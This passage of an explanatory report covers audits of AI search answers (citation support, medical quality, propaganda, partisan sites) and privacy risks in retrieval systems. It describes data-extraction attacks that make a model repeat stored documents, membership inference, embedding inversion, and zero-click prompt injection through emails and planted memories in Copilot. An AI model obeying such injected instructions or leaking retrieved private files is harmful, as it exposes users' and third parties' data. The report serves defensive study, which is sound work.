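| False claim | "A child who stayed conscious can't have a concussion" | A reliable medical reference |
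| Unsupported claim | "Keep the child awake", with links to pages that don't give this advice | The cited pages |
| Unreliable source | Correct advice taken from an anonymous forum post | Information about the publisher |
| Omitted warning | No mention that repeated vomiting needs urgent care | A list of what a good answer must include |

The advice to keep the child awake comes from a real AI Overview, and the other examples are invented. Each failure can occur without the others. The "12 weeks" answer was false even though the 2022 staff handbook, which the assistant cited, fully supported it. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a model correctly reproduces a fact from its training data but cites a page that doesn't mention it.

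### Do the cited pages support the claims?

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using Google's lists of trending queries in the United States. Google showed an AI overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 7.5% for searches about politics.

The researchers then checked the overviews in three steps:

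1. They saved each overview and the full text of the pages it cited, apart from social media and video sites.
2. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overview into single factual claims that made sense on their own.
3. The same model compared each claim with all the pages cited in that overview and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
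| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

If the last three labels are counted as unsupported, 11.0% of claims were unsupported: 4.1% of all claims were contradicted or in conflict, and 7.0% were not addressed. In one case, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its own source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of its sources mentioned, though the claim may well have been true.

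The 7,491 overviews contained 10,816 unsupported claims, an average of about 1.4 each. In 42% of overviews, every claim had support. The rest averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each, and 64 had no supported claims. Across the whole sample, about 8% of searches produced an overview with at least one unsupported claim. Half of the searches were about sport, so this is not an estimate for all use of Google.

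Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98; the other two verdicts were too lenient. The splitting step captured about 83% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so the audit left some claims unchecked.

The true rate could still be well below 11%. More than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one social media or video page, and the researchers had not collected those pages. If those pages supported every such claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims were also wrongly counted as unsupported because they relied on live information. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

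### How credible are the sources?

Xu and colleagues rated websites on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scored 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The average was 0.73 for sites cited in AI Overviews and 0.61 for all links on the first page of results.

In an earlier study, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's broad site categories, which can group a careful newspaper with a partisan outlet. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues also tried a coarser rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, the organisation whose data Aral and colleagues had used, and overviews still scored higher. The two studies also used different searches. Aral and colleagues used a fixed set of benchmark queries and collected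 their results before overviews reached their current scale.

The result also depends on how many search results the comparison includes.

| Search results compared | Average credibility, AI Overview sources | Average credibility, search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

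Half of all first-page links led to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. These links lower the page's average credibility, but the first result was, on average, slightly more credible than the sources cited in the overview.

A medical audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result when it compared the pages that overviews cited with the first five ordinary results for the same questions. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six standard criteria for health websites, such as naming a qualified author and disclosing funding. Cleveland Clinic, an academic hospital system, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations. WebMD, a commercial publisher, supplied 1.4% of the ordinary results and 2.0% of the citations.

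Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim support were largely independent, so citing better websites would not necessarily make Google's claims better supported. A model can cite a hospital's page for advice the hospital never gave, and it can summarise a poor blog accurately.

### Medical answers

Agnoli and colleagues took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Each question comes with a physician-written list of what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid. The researchers sent the questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, and Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

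The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it with the pages it cited. An automated classifier classed 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. Human reviewers judged a sample more leniently, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation.

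The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the physicians' lists. On an earlier set of answers, the model's grades had matched physicians' grades about as well as the physicians' grades matched one another.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Overviews containing a claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 22.2% of 2,065 |
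| Overviews recommending sufficiently urgent care in an emergency | 94.9% of 413 |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost and false statements for only 11%, so the accuracy score does not mean that nearly half of the statements were false. Some errors were still serious, including advice, flagged by physicians, to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 94.9% score for emergencies also means that the overview did not convey the right urgency in about 21 cases.

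The low completeness score is partly due to the test. HealthBench was designed for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews and so have more room for caveats. Its questions are also long, with a median of 31 words, but when the researchers looked only at shorter questions asked in a single message, the combined score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, from 39.3% to 39.6%.

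Claim support did not predict medical quality; its correlation with the combined score was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. This may be because the model writes mostly from its training and finds matching pages afterwards, or because the pages themselves are incomplete or out of date. The audit could not distinguish between these explanations, but either would make a link a poor sign that medical advice is correct.

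In an earlier audit, Desheng Hu and colleagues (2026) examined AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards. Readers are unlikely to notice a missing warning, since those who already know it have less need to ask. Checking the citations may not reveal the omission either, because every sentence in the answer can match its source.

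### Foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

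An answer passed only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results passed less often, but still more than half the time. Google's AI Overviews passed most of the time, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

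NPR used a looser standard to compare these products with ordinary search. An AI answer failed if it never challenged the false story, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries more often. The standard was lenient towards both AI products and search engines. A search engine could pass with one accurate link anywhere on the first page, even if few people would have opened it, and a chatbot could pass with a caveat late in its answer. Meta AI, for instance, presented a fabricated magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real, and noted only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

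The chatbots did much better here than models did in laboratory tests with a single false document. A live search can also return corrections, and some chatbots assessed where a claim came from. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. But Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A rumour that no one has investigated yet would therefore be a harder test.

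Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. This is a fair objection to treating the results as an overall error rate. It matters less when comparing the products, because they all received the same questions.

### Partisan sites in election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested another weakness of chatbots, which were citing websites that political organisations had set up to look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots, with prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

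The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT and Copilot were only four answers apart and the ranking is rough. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the gap could reflect the supply of articles more than political bias in the chatbots.

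The audit measured what the answers cited, not whether they were false, and an article from a campaign group can be accurate about its own candidate's policies. The harm is that a voter may take campaign material for independent reporting. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) gives an example from a separate test by NPR. Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network the Beacon belongs to in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

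Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. This suggests that a search product can keep at least some such sites out of its answers. However, NewsGuard's percentages imply that Gemini cited partisan sites in ten of 24 answers, so Google's protection may depend on the product or the sites involved.

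A single person can also gain a large share of chatbot citations. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* test of how often chatbots cite the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide that one man controls. Copilot cited it in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round, so a favourable audit result can go out of date within a single campaign.

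Voters can also miss information without reading anything false or partisan. The States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI with common questions about voting. The AI tools directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do.

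### Why do the rates differ so much?

The two audits of AI Overviews produced different results even for health claims. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of them, while the corrected estimate from Agnoli and colleagues was 56.7%. One reason is that Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages linked to each claim. A claim linked to the wrong source would therefore still count as supported in the first audit if another cited page supported it, but not in the second.

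The questions differed too. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, whereas HealthBench contains detailed questions from patients. The choice of classifier explains only part of the difference in results. The company that built Agnoli and colleagues' classifier applied it to AI Overviews on other subjects and found support for 67% of statements.

Audits also treat refusals differently. NewsGuard (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, about twice the rate of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web. Refusals had kept the earlier rate down because a chatbot that declines to answer cannot repeat a false claim.

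In a later NewsGuard audit that counted refusals as failures, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The two audits used different claims and definitions of failure, so the 24% is not evidence that Western chatbots improved on the earlier 35%.

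Combining several kinds of failure in one score raises the rate further. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error and 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Readers who see the 90% figure in a headline could easily think that nine in ten answers were false.

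Some high rates come from narrow tasks. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the original article and its publisher. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *We compared eight AI search engines*. The test measured how well these products credited publishers, not how often they misinformed people who asked ordinary questions, and the models behind them have since changed. Giving credit remains a weak point for ChatGPT, which was the worst of the four chatbots in the Forum AI study at crediting the outlets it drew on, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

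Companies can also change their products' responses to the exact questions an audit used. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google told NPR it had updated some of its responses. Repeating the test with the same questions would then show an improvement that may not extend to others, so a fair follow-up needs new questions of the same kind.

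### What have source labels achieved?

A source label describes a publisher, including details such as its owner or its record of accuracy. In May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its browser extension would show its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension costs $4.95 a month, so its labels reach only people who pay for it. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem its audits describe, which is a reason for independent groups to repeat its counts, though not a reason to dismiss them.

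There is little sign that the chatbots have adopted their own labels. In NewsGuard's election audit, 81 answers cited a partisan site, but only one answer warned about such a site. The audit tested the chatbots without the extension and did not examine whether a label would have made readers trust an answer less.

Incomplete credibility ratings are another obstacle. The index that Xu and colleagues used contains 11,520 websites but had scores for only 60% of the overviews' citations. New sites are especially likely to be missing. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site covering the state's Senate race, registered its web address on 30 May 2026. On 7 August, less than three months before the election, a local newspaper revealed who was behind it. The site's name gave readers no clue to this and resembled that of a separate local newspaper, the Juneau Independent.

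A rating for a whole website can also mislead when its pages vary. Facebook as a whole scores 0.41 on the index, while its news section scores 0.83. And because a source's quality is largely independent of whether it supports the claim, readers would have to open the cited page to check for the claim even if the label were accurate.

For partisan sites, a few words in the answer itself would probably be a more useful label, such as "according to the Alaska Navigator, which is run by the Republican-aligned group One Nation." People who never open a link or install an extension would still see it. The product would need reliable information about who owns the site. NPR, for example, could not find out who runs the network that includes the Kalamazoo Beacon. In such a case, the product could label the owner as unknown or use another source.

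## How can private information leak from a retrieval system?

In the simplest case, an assistant leaks private information by accident when it retrieves a file that the user was able to open but was never meant to see. Attackers can also extract stored documents, sometimes with questions that look ordinary. Retrieval makes a model less likely to reveal personal data from its training, but it puts the stored documents at risk.

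### Files that nobody meant to share

In a TikTok sketch from December 2026, an employee asks Microsoft Copilot to help write her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a secret restructuring plan and suggests that she prepare for her job to end in February. The sketch is fictional, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains how this could happen. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. Many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company, public links and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

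Before the assistant was available, someone like Brenda might have had to search through folders for hours, and that effort alone often kept such files private. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sells tools to prevent such leaks, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. He did not give a number.

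Correctly configured safeguards can also fail. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential, despite rules that should have blocked it. The emails were in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, so the error did not in itself show them to other people.

Private information can leak even when the user isn't looking for it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that includes identifiable details from a patient's file when answering a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy.

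### Five places where data can escape

In their review of privacy in RAG, Bodea and colleagues distinguish leakage from attacks. Leakage concerns what information gets out and where, while an attack is a method of getting it out. If a coworker reads Dana's medical details in an answer, the leakage is the same whether they found the details by accident or tricked the assistant into revealing them, so blocking such tricks would not prevent accidental leaks.

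The review identifies five points where leakage can begin. The examples in the table are invented.

| Point | What can escape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Whole files | Dana's note sits in a folder open to all staff |
| Embeddings | Text that someone reconstructs from the stored numbers | A thief copies the index and works out what the note was about |
| Retrieved chunks | Private passages that the question did not require | A general question about leave brings Dana's note into the model's input |
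| Answer | Private details, including in saved copies of the answer | The assistant mentions Dana's complications, and a log keeps the text |
| User's question | Whatever the user typed | An employee asks about leave before telling anyone about a pregnancy |

Of the 72 papers that Bodea and colleagues covered, 56% focus on attacks and 36% on protection. Researchers studying leaks from the document store have focused much less on staff with too much access than on removing personal details from documents. Bodea and colleagues also found very few tests on live systems, so most of the success rates below come from systems that researchers built themselves.

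### Getting a system to repeat its documents

Data extraction means getting a system to reveal passages from its store that the asker should not see. An attacker who sees only the system's answers can do this with a two-part question. One part resembles the wanted documents, so the retriever fetches them, and the other tells the generator to repeat the text it has received. This works because the generator receives the documents and the question together and has learned to follow instructions. Unless the builder adds a safeguard, nothing prevents the generator from revealing the retrieved text to the person asking.

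Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *The Good and The Bad*. They built one store from 200,000 doctor-patient conversations and another from 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator, they extracted 148 matching medical records using 250 questions about particular diseases, and 205 pieces of personal information using 250 questions aimed at contact details. When they steered the retriever with random web text, about 46% of questions to each store still produced word-for-word copies of its contents.

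In March 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested 25 customised versions of ChatGPT with uploaded files and got all 25 to reveal stored text within two questions (*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, 2024). With 100 questions, they copied 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a collection of about 1.57 million words (about 47,000 words). The percentage was lower for the collection because it was larger, not because it was better protected.

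Newer models are still vulnerable. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks, each limited to 200 questions. If a system retrieves four chunks per question, 200 questions can reveal at most 800 different chunks. The table shows the share of this maximum that two of the attacks extracted from a store of Enron emails. PoR explores a store through keywords, and RAG-Thief builds new questions from text it has already extracted.

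| Model | PoR | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

With four chunks per question, 88.3% of the maximum would be about 706 chunks, less than 1% of a store of 100,000. An attacker who could ask more questions would get more. In the table, DeepSeek-V3 looks safe against PoR, but RAG-Thief extracted nearly two-thirds of the maximum from it, so an operator should not rely on a test with a single attack.

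The researchers found that two factors explain most of the variation:

share extracted ≈ coverage × compliance

Coverage is the number of different chunks retrieved, as a share of the maximum. Compliance is the share of questions for which the model reproduces retrieved text. With Gemini 3 Flash, PoR had 88.4% coverage and 100% compliance, so the formula gives 88.4%, almost exactly the measured result. With DeepSeek-V3, coverage was still 75.4% but compliance was only 12%, so the formula gives 9%, close to the measured 6.8%.

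Models that were better at following instructions generally complied more often, with a correlation of 0.58. Systems whose answers stayed closer to their documents also tended to leak more. A change that reduces fabricated answers may therefore make extraction easier. The attacks are also starting to require fewer resources. *SNAPRAG* (2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need a language model to write the questions.

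### Extraction through ordinary questions

A filter can often recognise a request to copy documents. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called IKEA that avoids such requests by asking ordinary questions about the documents' subject, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders. It then uses the answers to find related topics it has not covered, and avoids topics on which the system provided no useful information.

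On a store of medical conversations, IKEA reached 88% of the maximum number of documents with 256 questions, even with filters on incoming questions. The same filters completely stopped two older attacks. On scales from 0 to 1, IKEA's answers scored only 0.27 for overlap in wording with the documents, but 0.69 for similarity of meaning. A paraphrase is enough to harm someone like Dana, because it still reveals the complications.

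Other researchers got much weaker results with IKEA. In *LeakDojo*, IKEA extracted between 1% and 31% of the maximum, depending on the model and store. These figures are lower partly because *LeakDojo* counts a chunk only if the answer reproduces enough of its wording. But IKEA's coverage, which does not depend on wording, was also only about 14% to 68%. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, measured average coverage of 24.5% across four stores. They confirmed that filters on questions missed IKEA, but found that it revealed much less sensitive detail than attacks that ask for copies.

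The format in which a system stores documents also affects how much private information leaks. Some systems reduce documents to short statements relating two things, such as "Dana – had – birth complications". Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that attackers obtained more sensitive information per word from these statements than from ordinary text, because the format removes the text around private facts. Documents split into fixed-length chunks leaked the least.

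### Finding out whether a document is in the store

Membership inference means working out from a system's answers whether a particular document is in its store. The attacker usually has the document already, so the harm comes from learning that the store contains it. For example, if a clinic's assistant searches letters about its patients, an attacker who works out that someone's letter is in the store learns that the person is a patient.

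The method works because a system tends to answer more accurately about a document it can retrieve, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this difference into a test:

1. A language model writes 30 specific questions that the target document answers and other documents probably do not.
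2. The attacker puts the questions to the system and counts the correct answers.
3. The attacker compares the score with scores for similar documents known to be absent from the store.

If absent documents typically score about 12 out of 30 and the target scores 27, the target is probably in the store. The test cost less than $0.02 per document. A classifier based on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of the test's questions as suspicious, compared with more than 90% for five of six earlier attacks on RAG privacy. With the threshold set so that 1% of absent documents were wrongly identified as present, the test detected about twice as many stored documents as earlier methods did.

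Even a 1% false-positive rate can be a problem for an attacker who tests many documents. If only 10 of 1,000 documents are in the store, a test that finds all 10 would also wrongly identify about 10 others, so half of its positive results would be false. The method also fails when the model can answer the questions from its training, because the document's presence then makes little difference. The questions themselves could reveal the attack, since Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, observe that they tend to be very similar to just one document in the store.

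### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, but it has to preserve meaning for search to work. Someone who copies the embeddings can exploit this. If v is the embedding of an unknown text and E is the embedding model, the attacker looks for a text t that makes E(t) as similar as possible to v:

t* = argmax similarity( E(t), v )

The guess "a change to someone's leave" would come closer to the embedding of Dana's note than "a delivery schedule", and "leave extended after a difficult birth" would come closer still. A program can refine its guesses automatically by checking whether each one comes closer than the last. The final guess may be a paraphrase, and names or figures may be wrong, because different texts can have very similar embeddings.

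The attacker also needs the right embedding model or a good substitute. Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested a related attack that builds questions to match chosen embeddings. It worked well when the attacker and the system used the same embedding model, but its coverage fell sharply when they used different ones.

A thief who gets the whole database may not need to reconstruct text from the embeddings, because systems usually store the original chunks alongside them. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting those stored chunks. An operator who treats embeddings as anonymisation could therefore leave both the embeddings and the text exposed.

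### When the attacker sends a document

An attacker without access to an assistant can still add text to the documents it searches. For example, a workplace assistant may search its user's mailbox, which can include an email from the attacker. If the email contains hidden instructions and the model follows them, the assistant can gather files using the user's permissions and send their contents to the attacker. Correct folder permissions do not prevent this, because the user is allowed to read the files.

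Some of these attacks are "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to open or click anything. In June 2025, researchers disclosed what they called the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. It used a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A year later, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw that exposed company files and login codes.

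On 3 December 2026, the security group Cato AI Labs disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Copilot, together called ReLeak. A single unread email could start each attack, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft has fixed all three flaws, and Cato knows of no affected customers. ReLeak was a disclosure by researchers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a campaign to steal data.

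Models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, and the repeated discoveries suggest that fixing individual flaws has not solved this underlying problem. These reports do not show how often criminals use such attacks.

### Questions, memories and web searches

A user's question can be more private than anything in the store. Bodea and colleagues point out that systems may keep questions in logs, conversation histories or temporary storage, and another user's question could later retrieve them. An employee who asks about parental leave before announcing a pregnancy may therefore create a new record of private information.

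Agents with long-term memory do this by design, and Jarin and colleagues showed in tests that these memories can leak to outsiders and remain after deletion. Many agents retrieve memories the same way they retrieve documents, so data extraction could in principle work on memories too.

Attackers can also write to an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (2026) describes CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws that the security company Varonis found and Microsoft has since fixed. The attack combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's long-term memory. A planted memory is especially worrying because it could influence conversations long after the user clicked the link.

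An agent that searches the web can leak private information through its search queries, even if its answer contains none. If a manager asks for help planning Dana's return to work, the agent may read the personnel note and then search for advice using Dana's name and diagnosis, which sends both to the search provider. Even without the name, several searches about one employer, a job title and a rare complication could be enough to identify someone. The manager may never see these searches, and checking the final answer would not reveal the leak.

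### Does retrieval protect the training data?

Retrieval can also reduce leaks of a model's training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, and attackers can get them to repeat it. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. They used 5,000 prompts to extract contact details and another 1,000 that gave the model the start of a training text to continue. The table shows how much training data they recovered.

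| Retrieved documents | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Training texts continued closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Emails from another organisation | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

An instruction to protect private data did not reduce the number of email addresses recovered, which was 252. Adding random characters reduced the number to 62, so part of the benefit may come from putting any other text in front of the prompt. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the retrieved text and less on what it memorised.

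But the store of emails leaked 20 email addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses of its own. Counting both sources, the total fell from 306 items without retrieval to 193 with it, but phone numbers rose from 27 to 82. These prompts did not ask the model to repeat its documents, so a data extraction attack on the same store might have revealed far more.

Retrieval from public, harmless documents can therefore improve privacy overall. A private store reduces some of the risk to people in the training data but creates a new risk to people in the files. The result may be worse for privacy overall if the files contain recent medical or personnel records. The experiment used one small, old model, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be today. The new risk is easier to control, because the operator can delete Dana's note from the store.

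## What protects personal data, and what does the protection cost?

The most reliable way to protect a private document is to keep it from reaching the language model. An organisation can leave the document out of the store, or check the user's permissions before retrieval. Other defences let the model read private text and try to limit what it reveals, which often makes answers slower or less accurate. Data protection law adds duties, such as deleting a person's data from the index as well as from the original file.

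### Leaving data out

Nobody can extract a document that isn't in the store, whether by accident, with a clever question or by stealing the index. The DSK therefore advises organisations to remove or anonymise any personal data the system doesn't need when they prepare the documents. An assistant that answers questions about leave needs the handbook and the policy update, but not Dana's note. Removing data also limits what the assistant can answer. Without the note, it couldn't tell a personnel officer when Dana is due back.

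Checking only a document's visible text can miss personal data. BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short note from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, points out that Word and PDF files regularly carry their authors' names in metadata. Those names are personal data whatever the document is about.

The DSK suggests that an organisation may manage with a smaller model as the generator, because the documents supply the facts. A smaller model may have memorised less personal data, and the organisation may be able to run it on its own computers. This keeps the files away from an outside provider, but it does not stop one employee from reading about another.

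### Removing identifiers

Masking replaces names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders or invented substitutes. Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025), in *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, used GPT-4.1 to do this. Accuracy was 75% to 90% for most types of detail, including 86% for first names, and reached 91% for last names. Their medical test text contained about four private details per sentence. If a tool has a 90% chance of catching each detail, and its misses are independent, it catches all four in 66% of sentences. The researchers designed their tool to prepare test questions, so one built for a live document store might do better.

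Even perfect masking leaves the surrounding context. "An employee's parental leave extended by four weeks after complications at the birth" still identifies Dana to colleagues who know about the baby. Removing the mention of complications as well would protect Dana better but leave less text to answer from.

### Synthetic documents

A more thorough method is to write a new document that keeps the useful content of the original. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. First, a language model identifies the important kinds of information in a collection, such as symptoms and treatment advice, extracts that information from each document and writes a new text from it. Then one model compares the new text with the original and lists privacy problems, and another rewrites the new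 text until the comparison finds no more.

The researchers then tried to extract private information with 250 prompts per store, using GPT-3.5 as the generator.

| Documents given to the model | Contact details extracted from a mix of emails and Wikipedia | Medical cases extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 167 | 75 |
| Simple paraphrases | 28 | 42 |
| Synthetic, first stage only | 3 | 12 |
| Synthetic, both stages | 0 | 0 |

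The result of zero successful attacks on medical cases does not rule out privacy leaks, because an attack counted as successful only if the output repeated at least ten tokens from an original. A synthetic record that described the same rare complication in new words would pass this test and could still expose the patient. The system also searches the original documents and swaps in the synthetic versions afterwards, so a thief who copied the database could still get the originals.

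Synthetic documents led to more accurate answers than the originals on two of four sets of factual questions and less accurate answers on the other two, with a largest drop of 17%. On medical questions, answers based on the synthetic documents were closer to the doctors' own than answers based on the originals. But the originals had barely improved on using no documents, so that test shows little about whether the synthetic text kept the important facts. When the researchers used a small model, Llama 3 8B, for part of the first stage, the answers were worse than without retrieval.

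Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) cites later research that found synthetic data alone does not fully prevent leaks.

### Permission checks before retrieval

A permission check limits a search to the chunks the user is allowed to read, so every chunk has to keep the access list of its source file.

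Checking permissions before selecting chunks, rather than after, can improve accuracy as well as privacy. In the parental-leave example, the assistant has room for two chunks, and the retriever ranks the handbook first, Dana's note second and the 2026 update third. If the system checks an ordinary employee's permissions before choosing the top two, it skips the note and passes the handbook and the update to the model. If it checks afterwards, it removes the note without replacing it, and the model receives only the outdated handbook.

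Permission checks do not protect files that people have shared too widely, and they do not help when hidden instructions in an email make the assistant act with the victim's own access rights. The system also bypasses these checks if it saves an answer it wrote for a personnel officer and reuses it for someone else.

Research on access control is limited. Bodea and colleagues rate it on scales from 0 to 1, giving it 0.65 for how prominently papers on RAG privacy discuss it but only 0.17 for maturity. The DSK, however, describes roles and access rights as proven measures that organisations can apply to the document store.

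Telling the model to keep a file secret is much weaker than a permission check. The model receives the instruction and the file in the same input, and the instruction only makes it less likely to reveal the contents. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024) states that no method can fully guarantee that a model will keep documents in its prompt secret. If an instruction works 99% of the time, independently for each question, someone who asks 200 questions has an 87% chance of at least one leak. Repeated questions don't add to the risk if a permission check keeps the file from reaching the model.

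### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of an output. For RAG, the record is usually one document. Let D and D′ be two document stores that differ by a single document, M the system, and O any set of possible answers. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every O:

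Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

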